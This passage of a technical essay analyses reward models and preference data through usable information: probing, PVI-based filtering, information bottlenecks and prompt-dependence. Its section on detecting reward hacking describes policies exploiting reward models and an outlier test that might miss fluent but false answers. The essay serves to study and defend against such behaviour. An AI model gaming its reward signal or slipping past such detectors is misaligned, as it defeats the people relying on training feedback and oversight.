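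The difference is proportionally larger in bits. A reader whose confidence always equals its accuracy would gain 0.046 bits at 62.5% and 0.065 bits at 64.9%. Both are small parts of the 1 bit in a balanced label, although some of the rest is noise in people's choices that no reader could predict. The study also reports 64.7% for a larger nonlinear evaluator, but that figure isn't comparable because it comes from different test pairs, longer inputs and different training.

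More input can also lower the linear probe's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5% when Kirin reduced the input from 2,048 numbers to 512, and fell to 60.6% with the states from all four passes, although the interval for this fall just includes zero. By the earlier approximation, estimating 2,048 weights from 32,000 comparisons without a penalty on large weights loses about 0.05 bits, more than the 0.04 bits that a well-calibrated reader gains at 61.5% accuracy. Kirin did apply a penalty, which should have reduced the loss.

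Kirin has withdrawn two figures from an earlier version of the study, 95.2% for the evaluator and 84.5% for the linear probe. The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reversed the order, the evaluator's accuracy under the same scoring rule fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. The linear probe's test set contained mirror images of comparisons from its training set.

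Kirin had also concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each reply. A linear probe cannot test this, because applying weights w to the difference between two states gives w · R_A − w · R_B, which is one reply's score minus the other's. A nonlinear network that took both replies as input together did 0.7 points better than one that scored them separately, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so the question remains open.

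### A working rule

These cases suggest that a researcher who claims information is available should measure it with the reader that will rely on it, while one who claims it is absent should use the strongest reader they can train.

The rule follows because adding rules to a predictive family never raises its lowest achievable loss. If a linear reader can predict the target well, then so can any family that includes the linear rules, given enough data. If a large family cannot predict the target, neither can any smaller family within it. Neither inference works in reverse, because a large family may predict the target when a smaller one within it cannot.

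The rule prevents two errors in the example of a preference for longer answers only on complex questions. A developer who tried only a logistic reader would wrongly conclude that length and complexity carry no information about preference. If the developer instead tried only a reader that can multiply length by complexity, they would wrongly conclude that a linear head could use that information.

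The strongest reader is the one with the lowest loss on held-out examples, and it is not always the largest. BERT, for example, did poorly in Turkish and when labels were few. The search should therefore include simple readers, small inputs and penalties on large weights. A developer who tries only one large network may mistake overfitting for missing information.

Information that every trained reader misses could still be present in a language model's states, as with the encrypted messages. Showing that it is absent requires proof that it never reached the reader. Kirin found such a case in an earlier set-up that cut long conversations off at 384 tokens. In 615 of the 8,000 test comparisons, the two replies differed only after the cut, so the model received identical inputs and no probe could have told them apart.

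A claim that information is available to a reader has limits too, because the reader may not act on it. This hardly matters for a fixed linear head, which contributes only its score. For a policy, a developer can test whether the information guides its actions by using the intervention in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, which edits the policy's internal state along the direction that a probe reads. If the information does guide the policy, the edit should change its action as predicted, and by more than a random edit of the same size.

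The rule needs an addition for claims that one representation holds more information than another. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) studied a model that generates human movement by repeatedly refining an estimate of the finished motion. A linear probe on the model's last layer predicted the finished motion's balance better than a calculation from the model's current estimate did. This could mean that the layer holds information missing from the estimate, or only that it holds the same information in a form that a linear probe can read more easily. To tell these apart, the paper requires a reader of the layer to beat an equally flexible reader of the estimate, or to improve on the estimate when it has both. An auditor who claims that a reward model holds more information about accuracy than its scores do should meet the same standard by giving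 the scores a reader as flexible as the one used on R.

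## How much of a preference dataset can a reward model use?

A comparison between two responses carries at most 1 bit about which one the labeller chose, and the models that researchers have tested extract far less. *Data Checklist* measured 0.117 bits per comparison in one widely used dataset and 0.025 in another. A developer can make such measurements before training a reward model and use them to find where the usable information comes from, for example whether most of it comes from response length.

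### Testing what a feature contributes

*Data Checklist* defines ten tests, which form five pairs of opposites. Each test compares an estimate of usable information with a tolerance ε. The researchers set ε at 0.01 bits because an estimate can land slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero.

Let X be the text of a comparison, Y the recorded label and Φ a feature of the text, such as the difference in length between the two responses. Let Φ′ be a version of the text without that feature. Five of the tests matter most for preferences:

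- *Viability* passes if I_V(X→Y) > ε. The reader can learn something from the text.
- *Applicability* passes if I_V(Φ→Y) > ε. The feature alone helps to predict the label.
- *Sufficiency* passes if I_V(X→Y | Φ) < ε. The text adds almost nothing for a reader that already has the feature.
- *Necessity* passes if I_V(X→Y | Φ′) > ε. The original text adds something to the version without the feature.
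- *Exclusivity* passes if I_V(Φ′→Y) < ε. The version without the feature is almost useless.

Whether a pass is desirable depends on the feature. A developer would prefer length to fail the applicability test, since a longer response is not necessarily better. Profanity should pass that test in a dataset about harmful responses but fail the sufficiency test, because harm involves more than swearing. When the researchers tried a list of 1,383 profane words on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, profanity passed the applicability test and failed the sufficiency test.

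### How much of the information was length

The 2024 experiments used T5-base, a language model with about 220 million parameters, as the predictive family. A current reward model could probably extract more information, so the figures are most useful for comparing one feature or dataset with another.

The researchers tested three datasets. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, and upvotes determine which comment counts as preferred. Anthropic's HH dataset has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, in which crowdworkers chose between two responses from a model. UltraFeedback has 64,000 pairs, and its labels come from scores that GPT-4 assigned. The tests of length gave these results:

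| Test | SHP (bits) | HH-helpful (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 0.117 | not reported | Passes |
| Applicability | 0.066 | 0.037 | Passes |
| Sufficiency | 0.069 | 0.079 | Fails |
| Necessity | 0.073 | not reported | Passes |
| Exclusivity | 0.031 | not reported | Fails |

A reader that is right 70% of the time and always assigns 70% probability to its answer gets about 0.119 bits, which is about as much as T5 got from the full text of SHP. Length alone provided as much information as that reader would get if both figures were 65%.

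The applicability and sufficiency figures add up to the usable information in length and text together, because the loss with length alone cancels in the sum. The totals are 0.135 bits for SHP and 0.116 for HH-helpful, so length accounts for about half of the total in SHP and a third in HH-helpful. The researchers conclude that the artefact is more common in web data than in crowdsourced data, although they compared only one dataset of each kind.

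The SHP total is higher than the 0.117 bits from the text alone, even though anyone with the text can count its words. Stating the length may have made it easier for T5 to use, or the difference may be estimation error. The estimates certainly contain some error, because the exclusivity and necessity figures add up to only 0.104 bits for the original text together with the version without length differences. This total should be at least 0.117 bits, since extra input cannot lower the best achievable result. The shortfall of 0.013 bits is larger than the tolerance, so passing or failing a test by a hundredth of a bit is weak evidence. The length results have wider margins.

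The necessity result also shows that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. To remove differences in length, the researchers repeated the shorter response until it was as long as the other. A reader with unlimited computation could spot the repetition and work out the original lengths, so the change removes almost no Shannon information, and length would fail a necessity test based on that measure. Length was necessary for T5 because the model evidently could not undo the change.

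Other features mattered less. The rarity of the words in each response gave 0.006 bits in SHP, below the tolerance, though it exceeded the tolerance in some specialist forums such as *askscience*. In one forum the figure was −0.086 bits. A negative figure is possible because an average PVI over part of a dataset is not true usable information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also points out. In UltraFeedback, the non-English text gave only 0.0003 of the 0.0247 usable bits. The researchers infer that when training on UltraFeedback improves a chatbot's performance in other languages, the improvement comes from the English data.

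### Size, noise and contrast

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four preference datasets by size, label noise and "information content". They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

More data improved accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. The gain was largest for SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, at 2.4–4.7% per doubling of the data. On RewardBench, a benchmark that covers several kinds of task, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave a better score than training on 140,000 from HH. Neither Shannon information nor usable information reflects the size of a dataset, because both describe the average comparison and usable information assumes that the reader finds its best rule. The Bayesian measure described earlier does depend on the number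 of labels. To capture the RewardBench result, a developer would have to train on one dataset and measure log loss on comparisons from the benchmark.

To test label noise, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training comparisons. This is a severe loss of Shannon information, leaving each label with at most 0.119 bits about the original label. Yet the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. As with the random errors discussed earlier, pooling many labels can still reveal the right answer. The swaps shrink any preference's distance from 50% to 0.4 of its original size, so detecting it takes about six times as many labels (1/0.4²).

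These percentages overstate how well the models did. If a model's best accuracy is 65%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would still reach 77% of that. The lowest result, 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH, could therefore be close to chance.

Noise would change the estimate of usable information even where it leaves accuracy unchanged, as overfitting does. Suppose a model trained without the swaps would be certain of the right answer, but the same model trained with them gives that answer a probability of 70%. Its accuracy on the original labels stays at 100%, but the estimate falls from 1 bit to 0.485 bits. Recalibration could recover the lost 0.515 bits. Shen and colleagues did find that noise moved predictions towards 50%. Because their models had been overconfident, this improved calibration, and on UltraFeedback the average gap between confidence and accuracy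 fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

Random swaps are also a mild kind of noise. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), noise in preference data typically depends on the example, labellers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and pooling labels cannot correct a mistake that most labellers share.

Shen and colleagues measured information content by how much the two responses differ, using the cosine similarity between their embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise each text). This corresponds to neither Shannon nor usable information, because it doesn't depend on the label. Two medical answers may differ only by the word "not", and one of them may be dangerous, while two very different poems may be equally good. Training on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.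 A developer could capture this dependence on the model by measuring usable information separately for each one.

### Removing comparisons with negative PVI

The *Data Checklist* researchers also used pointwise usable information to filter data. They scored training comparisons with T5-base, removed those with a PVI below zero and trained Mistral-7B, a larger language model, on the rest. They trained it with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats

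β × log(response's probability under the chatbot / its probability under the starting model)

as the reward for a response, and trains the chatbot to give chosen responses a higher reward than rejected ones.

| Training data | Comparisons | Reward accuracy | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-harmless, all | 43,000 | 72.74% | 60.42% |
| HH-harmless, filtered by PVI | 35,000 | 73.53% | 64.63% |
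| HH-harmless, random subset | 35,000 | 71.40% | 60.72% |
| UltraFeedback, all | 61,000 | 72.35% | 55.05% |
| UltraFeedback, filtered by PVI | 34,000 | 71.00% | 55.50% |

Reward accuracy is how often the chosen response has the higher DPO reward. Preference accuracy is how often the chatbot gives the chosen response the higher probability. On HH-harmless, filtering raised preference accuracy by 4.2 points and reward accuracy by 0.8 points, though the second gain is small enough to be due to chance. On UltraFeedback, filtering removed 44% of the data and lowered reward accuracy by 1.35 points, so its main benefit was reducing the compute needed for training.

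The difference may be because T5 predicted UltraFeedback's labels too poorly to be much use at finding its errors. Because the labels are balanced, a negative PVI means a wrong prediction, so the filter removes every comparison on which T5 disagrees with the label. Suppose that 10% of the labels in each dataset are wrong and that T5's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes. The shares of comparisons removed then imply that about half of those removed from HH-harmless would be mislabelled, compared with only 13% of those removed from UltraFeedback and 10% if comparisons were removed at random.

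T5 may also have missed errors that it had memorised. Its predictions matched about 82% of the HH-harmless labels, while Mistral, about thirty times larger, reached 73% reward accuracy on held-out comparisons. This suggests that T5 was scoring comparisons from its own training data. A developer can avoid this by training the scoring model on one half of the data and scoring the other half.

The researchers used a simpler filter for length, removing SHP pairs in which one response was more than twice as long as the other. This left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. Preference accuracy fell by only 0.11%, and the trained model's average response shrank from 109 words to 57.

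### Errors, hard cases and minority views

A comparison may have a low PVI because the label is wrong. *Data Checklist* examines the eight lowest-scoring comparisons in HH-harmless and classifies three as mislabelled and three as ambiguous. In one, a user asked how to get a fake license plate to avoid the police. One response claimed that governments sell fake plates, and the other asked whether the user was hiding from the police. The labeller preferred the first, and T5 gave that label a probability of about 13%. These eight are the most extreme cases, so they are weak evidence about the other 8,000 or so comparisons that the filter removed.

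A low PVI can also mean that the label is right but too hard for this model to predict. A small model may not follow the reasoning that shows why one answer is correct. Some comparisons are hard because one response is better in some respects and worse in others. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) estimates this conflict directly and selects the pairs where it is smallest.

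The labeller may also want something that most labellers do not. Suppose 80% of people prefer short answers and 20% prefer detailed ones, and the model is not told who labelled each comparison. Its best prediction is an 80% chance that the short answer is preferred, so majority labels have a PVI of 0.68 bits and minority labels −1.32 bits. Removing labels with negative PVI deletes every minority label and leaves the rest unanimous. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the labels would put the score gap between short and detailed answers at 1.39. With unanimous labels, a larger gap always fits better, so the gap keeps growing until the limits of training stop it.

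*Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes disagreement between labellers largely to differences in perspective rather than noise. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for detecting spam labellers and found that some methods were far more likely than others to remove honest labellers with unusual opinions. Most spammers gave labels distributed much like those of good labellers. Under most methods, removing more labellers reduced the variety of opinion without catching spam more accurately.

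Further evidence can help separate the three causes. A labeller who made a slip will often choose differently when asked again, while one with a settled preference will not. If a stronger model gives the same label a high PVI, the comparison was probably just hard. The developer can also tell the model who labelled each comparison. In the example of short and detailed answers, this could raise the minority's PVI from −1.32 bits to +1 bit, but it would not raise the PVI of an isolated slip. Many of these checks are impossible with one anonymous label per comparison, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes distinguishing genuine variation from error as a practical challenge.

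### Selecting data for a purpose

PVI measures how well a model can predict a comparison's recorded label, but this doesn't determine whether the comparison is worth training on. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural minorities, makes the opposite choice from *Data Checklist*. It keeps only the minority's comparisons that a general reward model gets wrong, since the others reflect preferences that the general model already captures. This usually leaves a third to a half of the data, and the paper reports data efficiency of 170–280%. *DEFT* (2026) also keeps difficult examples. It scores them with a model that has not yet been trained on preferences, on the theory that this model can learn the most from them.

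*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each of 5,000 UltraFeedback comparisons would improve predictions on a validation set, then compares the effects of further training on the lowest, middle and highest thirds. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The lowest third made predictions on test data worse, and the highest led to overfitting. This agrees with a test in *Data Checklist*, where UltraFeedback comparisons with middle to fairly high PVI gave the best reward accuracy and those with the lowest PVI gave the worst.

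Exact estimates took about ten hours for a model with a billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two faster scores. One is the current model's log loss on a comparison minus the log loss of a model trained on the validation set. The term for the empty input cancels, so this equals the difference in the comparison's PVI between the two models. The other is the gap between the DPO rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Keeping comparisons in the middle range on both scores left 64% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. According to a language model judge, the model trained on this subset beat its starting version on 84.0% of UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 77.6% for training on the full data and 74.8% for a random 64%. Training on only the discarded comparisons still gave 64.3%.

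The selected comparisons also varied between models, overlapping more within a model family than across families. A small model's PVI scores therefore may not reliably indicate what a larger model can use, although T5's scores helped Mistral on HH-harmless.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) give each comparison a weight instead of keeping or removing it. They calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the trained model's loss on a trusted set of comparisons, and adjust the weights to lower that loss. In one experiment, the trusted labels came from qualified people or from automatic checks of science, maths and coding answers. Training on 155,577 public comparisons with these weights gave a loss of 0.578 on held-out trusted comparisons, 15% lower than without weights. The best method that selected a subset reached 0.619.

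Lowering this loss is equivalent to raising an estimate of usable information, although Driss and colleagues do not describe their method in those terms. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 in natural logarithms, so the reward model's estimated usable information about the trusted labels rose from about 0.02 bits to 0.17. This estimate is closer to what a developer wants than PVI on the original labels, because a comparison can be easy to predict and still train the model on the wrong standard. The method requires enough trusted labels, and Driss and colleagues had 6,796 for setting the weights.

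Shannon information is more useful for choosing which comparisons to label. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) picks the comparison whose label would have the most mutual information with the reward model's unknown parameters. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible, and one gives response A a 90% chance of winning while the other gives it 10%. Their average prediction is 50%, and the label would provide 0.531 bits about which model is right. If both models predicted 50%, the label would provide no information about which is right. PVI computed from the average prediction would be zero in both cases, so it can't be used to identify the more informative comparison.

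### Limiting the push against rejected responses

Usable information can also change how a model learns from a comparison that stays in the dataset. *VPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a failure of DPO known as the *squeezing effect*. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses. If a rejected response is already unlikely, lowering its probability further tends to move probability to whatever output is already most likely, which may be neither response in the comparison.

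Suppose a model gives 94% to an unrelated answer, 5% to the chosen answer and 1% to the rejected one. A training step that only pushes down the rejected answer's probability raises the internal scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, the unrelated answer rises to 97.7% and the chosen answer falls to 2.1%. DPO also pushes up the chosen answer's probability, which would more than offset the fall in this small example. In a language model, however, the two responses are long sequences whose words the model predicts in different contexts, so the upward push need not offset the fall.

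VPO limits the downward push according to how similar the two responses are. Comparing their words is unreliable in mathematics, because a wrong solution can begin like a correct one and two correct solutions can use different steps. Wang and colleagues therefore measure similarity by calculating the usable information for each pair. They argue that a single fixed limit cannot adapt to how noisy or informative each pair is.

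They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, constructing 30,000–40,000 pairs for each model. For the Qwen base model, they report improvements over DPO of 7.80% on MATH500 and 13.25% on AMC23, two sets of mathematics problems. The results support limiting the push, but they are weaker evidence that usable information is the best way to do it. *Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats the same effect without usable information, by scaling the push according to the model's competence. VPO uses usable information to compare two solutions, whereas *Data Checklist* uses it to measure how well a model can predict people's choices.

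### When to filter

The case for filtering is that errors are common and reward models learn them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* found suspect labels in preference data from every kind of source it examined. It warns that models memorise these labels and that policies then exploit the resulting flaws. Filtering also takes little compute, and on HH-harmless it worked better than removing data at random. How much to remove depends on the dataset. In simulations, *Users as Annotators* (2025) found that strict filtering of inattentive users worked best when many users were careless, but removing a small share was enough when most paid attention.

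One objection to filtering by predictability is that it favours whatever the model already finds easy, including shortcuts such as length. For a model that relies on length, a comparison in which the longer response wins has a higher PVI than one in which a short, accurate response wins. Accuracy on held-out labels may not reveal the harm, because those labels come from the same population. In the example where 80% of people prefer short answers, a model that always favours short answers is right 80% of the time, whether or not its training data includes the minority's labels. Log loss on an unfiltered test set does reveal the difference, because it penalises overconfidence.

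Filtering is easiest to justify when there is independent evidence of an error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only contradictions, such as a chosen response rated "normal" against a rejected one rated "good", and models other disagreements. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because labellers could not agree on the preferred output. This makes the dataset cleaner but leaves out the questions that divided people. When several people have labelled the same comparison, a developer can train on their disagreement instead. A 2024 method, also called *VPO* but unrelated to usable information, trains the model to predict a probability based on the number of votes for each response, so a four-to-one vote counts for less than a unanimous one.

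## Does a reward or oversight model preserve what people meant?

Whether a developer concludes that a model has preserved the intended target depends on where they look for the target and which reader they assume. Two small models show how the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

### Two models, two rankings

Suppose the target T is whether an answer is accurate, and half of all answers are accurate. Model A has two internal switches, S₁ and S₂, each on (1) for half of the answers. An answer is accurate exactly when one switch is on and the other is off (*exclusive-or*). Model B has one switch, which indicates an accurate answer when on and an inaccurate answer when off, and is wrong 10% of the time.

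| | Shannon information about T | Linear reader | Two-layer reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Model B | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

A linear reader gets no usable information from model A for the same reason that the earlier logistic reader got none from length and question complexity. If a linear head puts weights b and c on the two switches, an accurate answer's score minus an inaccurate one's is b, −b, c or −c with equal probability, so the head picks the accurate answer half the time. A two-layer network can add max(0, S₁ − S₂) and max(0, S₂ − S₁), which gives 1 for accurate answers and 0 for inaccurate ones.

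Accuracy can be above chance even when usable information is zero bits. A rule that labels a single answer accurate whenever either switch is on is right for three of model A's four combinations. But a logistic reader confident enough to use the rule would have a worse log loss overall, because it would lose more on the fourth combination than it gained on the other three.

Model A is better by Shannon information, but model B is better by usable information for a linear head. Both rankings are correct, but they support different decisions. Because model A provides a full bit, a developer who can train a two-layer head could identify accurate answers without error, but that is no reason to use model A with a linear head. Model B provides only 0.531 bits of Shannon information, so no head of any size can be right more than 90% of the time from that switch. Improving on that requires retraining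 the rest of the model or using other evidence.

The linear figures are a reason to choose model B if the developer will keep the usual linear head. They do not show that model A has lost any information, or that model B's current head gives any weight to the switch.

### The text, the internal states and the score

A developer can measure information about T in the text of the question and answer, in the model's internal states R, or in the final score. Shannon information cannot increase from the text to R or from R to the score. It rarely decreases from the text to R, because a transformer almost always gives different texts different states. Usable information can increase from the text to R, as the model computes helpful features, and then decrease sharply when the head reduces R to one number.

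Shannon information is especially misleading for the score because an unrounded score can hold everything the text reveals about T in digits too small to affect the policy.

One remedy is to round the score to a precision that matters in training. Another is to measure usable information for a reader that must treat higher scores as better. This reader gives the first of two answers a probability of winning of

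1 / (1 + e^(−k × gap))

where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's, and k can be any number from zero upwards. If the score tends to favour inaccurate answers, the reader does best with k = 0 and gets zero bits. An unrestricted reader could reverse the scores and learn something from them, but a policy in training only ever raises its score.

Measurements of R and of the score separate four cases:

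| Case | Strongest reader of R | New linear head on R | Existing score | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails | Fails | Fails | Better evidence in the input, or a retrained model |
| Present but unreadable by the head | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | A nonlinear head, or more training of the layers below it |
| Readable but not expressed in the score | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Refitting the head to labels for the target |
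| Expressed in the score | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | No change needed for answers like those tested |

"Succeeds" here means that the reader predicts T better than simple features such as length do. Without that condition, a score that rewards length could appear to express accuracy wherever accurate answers are longer. Model A contains the information, but a linear head cannot read it. The information in model B is readable, and whether the score expresses it depends on the head's weights. Real models will often fall between these cases, and the information may be present even if every reader a developer has trained fails.

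### Penalising what a reward model stores

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built an information measure into reward-model training. They place a representation S between the text X and the score, and aim to maximise

I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y)

The first term is the information S carries about the human label Y. The second is the information S carries about the text beyond what the label reveals, and β controls the penalty on it. This trade-off is called an *information bottleneck*.

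Neither term is practical to calculate for long texts, so Miao and colleagues train on a lower bound. For each answer, an encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the numbers in S, and random noise of size σ is added to μ. A small network then turns S into a score. Training raises

log P(chosen beats rejected) − β × (D for the chosen answer + D for the rejected answer)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer's distribution over S and a standard normal distribution. Each number in S contributes

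½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

to D, in nats. The contribution is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes that number pure noise. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 it is 3.81 nats, so storing something precisely is expensive. The policies did best with 128 numbers in S and β = 0.1.

The bound combines usable information and Shannon information. Its preference term is based on the log loss of one small network, so improving this term raises usable information for networks of that kind, as with the variational estimates described earlier. Its penalty term is an upper limit on I(X;S), which applies to every reader. This limit is possible because of the noise. No reader can reliably recover differences much smaller than σ, so S cannot encode a text in its later decimal places. The limit would not apply if a developer later scored answers from μ alone.

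The penalty also applies to information about preference. Since the encoder computes S from the text, I(X;S|Y) equals I(X;S) − I(S;Y), and the bound omits the I(S;Y) term. This matters little when S holds many bits about the text, because the label carries at most one bit.

A more serious problem is that the objective defines relevance by the recorded label rather than the intended target. Suppose length and accuracy each take 1 bit to store, but length provides 0.04 bits about the label and accuracy provides 0.02. If β is 0.03, storing length raises I(S;Y) − β I(X;S) by 0.01, while storing accuracy lowers it by 0.01. The bottleneck would keep length and discard accuracy.

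InfoRM nevertheless did better than a standard reward model in experiments. Miao and colleagues ran simulations in which a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, and in one version they reversed a quarter of its labels. When policies were trained against a standard reward model, their scores from that model eventually rose while their scores from the simulated human fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. In tests with real human labels, GPT-4 compared the policies' responses to helpfulness prompts. The InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 12.0%. Against a standard policy with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%.

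*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the 2025 successor, tested reward models built on four language models. On four benchmarks that differed from the training data, InfoRM was more accurate than the standard reward model in all 16 combinations of language model and benchmark, by an average of 2.0 percentage points. On held-out comparisons from the training datasets, the average gain was only 0.3 points. TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, is the benchmark whose target is closest to factual accuracy. InfoRM's gain on it ranged from 0.6 points with Qwen2.5 to 6.2 points with Llama 2.

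On harmlessness prompts, policies trained with the standard reward model and a drift penalty beat those trained with InfoRM alone for two of the four language models. For Qwen2.5, the standard reward model's policy won 37.8% of comparisons and lost 29.7%. InfoRM did better in both cases once the researchers added a new penalty for responses far from the starting model's responses in S.

These results fit usable information better than Shannon information. An ordinary representation almost always keeps everything in the text, so a noisy, penalised S can only hold less. Measured by Shannon information about T, InfoRM should be no better than a standard reward model and could be worse, yet it predicted unfamiliar comparisons more accurately. This is probably because a reader with limited training examples has less noise to fit, which is also why removing irrelevant dimensions from data was useful.

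Both InfoRM papers also claim that the bottleneck filters out length, because policies trained with it wrote much shorter responses. This shows that the score rewards length less, but S may still contain information about length. A developer could test this by training one probe on S to predict length and another to predict accuracy.

### Detecting reward hacking in the bottleneck

Miao and colleagues also noticed that responses which exploit the reward model tend to be outliers in S. The 2025 paper turns this into a test:

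1. Compute the mean and covariance of S for the starting model's responses.
2. Measure how far each of the trained policy's responses lies from that mean, relative to the normal spread in each direction (the *Mahalanobis distance*).
3. Calculate the probability of a distance at least that large if the response came from the starting distribution, assumed to be Gaussian.
4. Report the share of responses for which this probability is below 1%.

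If nothing has changed, about 1% of responses should be flagged as outliers. With standard reward models, the share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, outliers in the bottleneck model's states largely matched the responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking. Outliers in a standard reward model's states did not reliably match hacked responses. The bottleneck therefore seems to make hacking easier to detect with a simple distance rule, which is a gain in usable information.

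The test detects departures from the starting model's responses, so it could also flag a new kind of response that people would prefer. GPT-4's labels covered excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition, so the test's agreement with them is weak evidence that it would catch a fluent, relevant answer that is false.

### Probing six kinds of preference

A score does not show which qualities produced it. In an example from *Probing Preference Representations*, a reward model scored two answers about mitochondria, giving 1.23 to a short, correct one and −0.92 to a long, incorrect one. The scores could reflect correctness, brevity or both.

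To separate such qualities, the paper introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, the researchers freeze a reward model, train a linear classifier on its final internal state using about 10,000–15,000 labelled answers, and test the classifier on about 1,000 more. Each task has an easy version with two labels and a hard version with three. Because the classifier is newly trained for each task, MRMBench measures what a linear classifier can read from R, whether or not the reward model's existing score expresses it.

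The best reward model averaged 79.6% on the easy version, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same Llama model. Its largest gain was in harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%, while correctness rose only from 69.4% to 72.6%. No reward model did well on all six tasks.

Some of these accuracies may mostly reflect how common each label is. Five reward models built on different language models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which is unlikely unless their probes gave nearly every answer the same label. If 90.9% of the test answers have that label, a probe could get this score without any information from the reward model. Two different reward models also share the highest correctness score in the main comparison, 74.5%. If that is also the base rate, no correctness probe in the comparison beat it. Usable information avoids this ambiguity because it compares a probe's loss with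 the loss of a predictor that uses only the base rates.

The researchers also tested whether the probes predict the quality of trained policies. They trained ten reward models, using two sizes of Llama model and between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, and then trained a copy of the same chatbot with each. For every dimension, the correlation between probe accuracy on the hard version and the chatbot's win rate was above 0.8. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95. Larger models and more comparisons could also have improved the probes and the policies separately, so the result does not show that a policy benefits from everything a probe can extract.

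In a second experiment, the researchers used the internal states during training, ignoring an answer's reward when its state was far from the centres of all the known preference clusters. The resulting chatbot had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. These figures come from one training run, but they suggest that R contained information about when the score was unreliable.

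### Does the score depend on the question?

A reward model can predict preference labels well even when its scores depend little on the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking pairs of responses from two datasets and replacing each prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between a strong reward model's scores for the two responses stayed centred on their original values. Ordinary training allows this because each pair of responses typically appears with only one prompt, so a model can lower its loss using the responses alone.

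Mao and colleagues split the score gap for each pair of responses into a *prompt-free* part, which depends only on the responses, and a *prompt-related* part. They define the split using Shannon information between preference labels sampled from the reward model's probabilities. A label sampled from the prompt-related part must carry no information about the model's preference averaged over prompts. The prompt-free part must carry no information about the model's preference beyond that average. Constant labels would satisfy both conditions, so Mao and colleagues also maximise the entropy of the prompt-related label.

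In practice, they find the prompt-free gap by searching for the number d that makes

average over prompts of 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap − d))) = ½

with more weight on prompts that are more likely to have produced the two responses. Suppose two questions are equally plausible, and the first response leads by 3 points on one and by 1 point on the other. Then d is 2, and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. The first response gets a higher score for both questions, but the second response is relatively better suited to the second question.

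Drawing labels at random also prevents information from being hidden in the score's digits. If two answers' scores differ by 0.002, the higher-scoring answer has a 50.05% chance of winning, so the label carries less than a millionth of a bit about which answer scored higher.

All these labels come from the reward model, so the split alone doesn't show whether the model's preferences match people's. A large prompt-free part may be justified, for example because gibberish is a bad response to almost any question. A prompt-related part can also be wrong, as when a model rewards length only on complex questions.

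Using the split in training gives better evidence. Mao and colleagues prioritize comparisons in which the chosen response does not already have a large prompt-free advantage, and postpone the others. When they trained on a dataset in which the chosen response was longer 80% of the time, their method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. In another test, they added copies of comparisons with the preference reversed and an instruction to make the answer as short or as long as possible, whichever justified the reversal. With these copies, ordinary training scored 46.4% and the new method 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from ordinary training without them.

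The gains were larger on 300,000 comparisons from a standard collection, where accuracy rose from 72% to 82% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 75% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both methods used the same comparisons, so the improvement came from how the reward model learned, not from extra human feedback. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real score may not split exactly into a sum of two parts, so they do not use the prompt-related part as a score.

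### Model judges that give the wrong verdict

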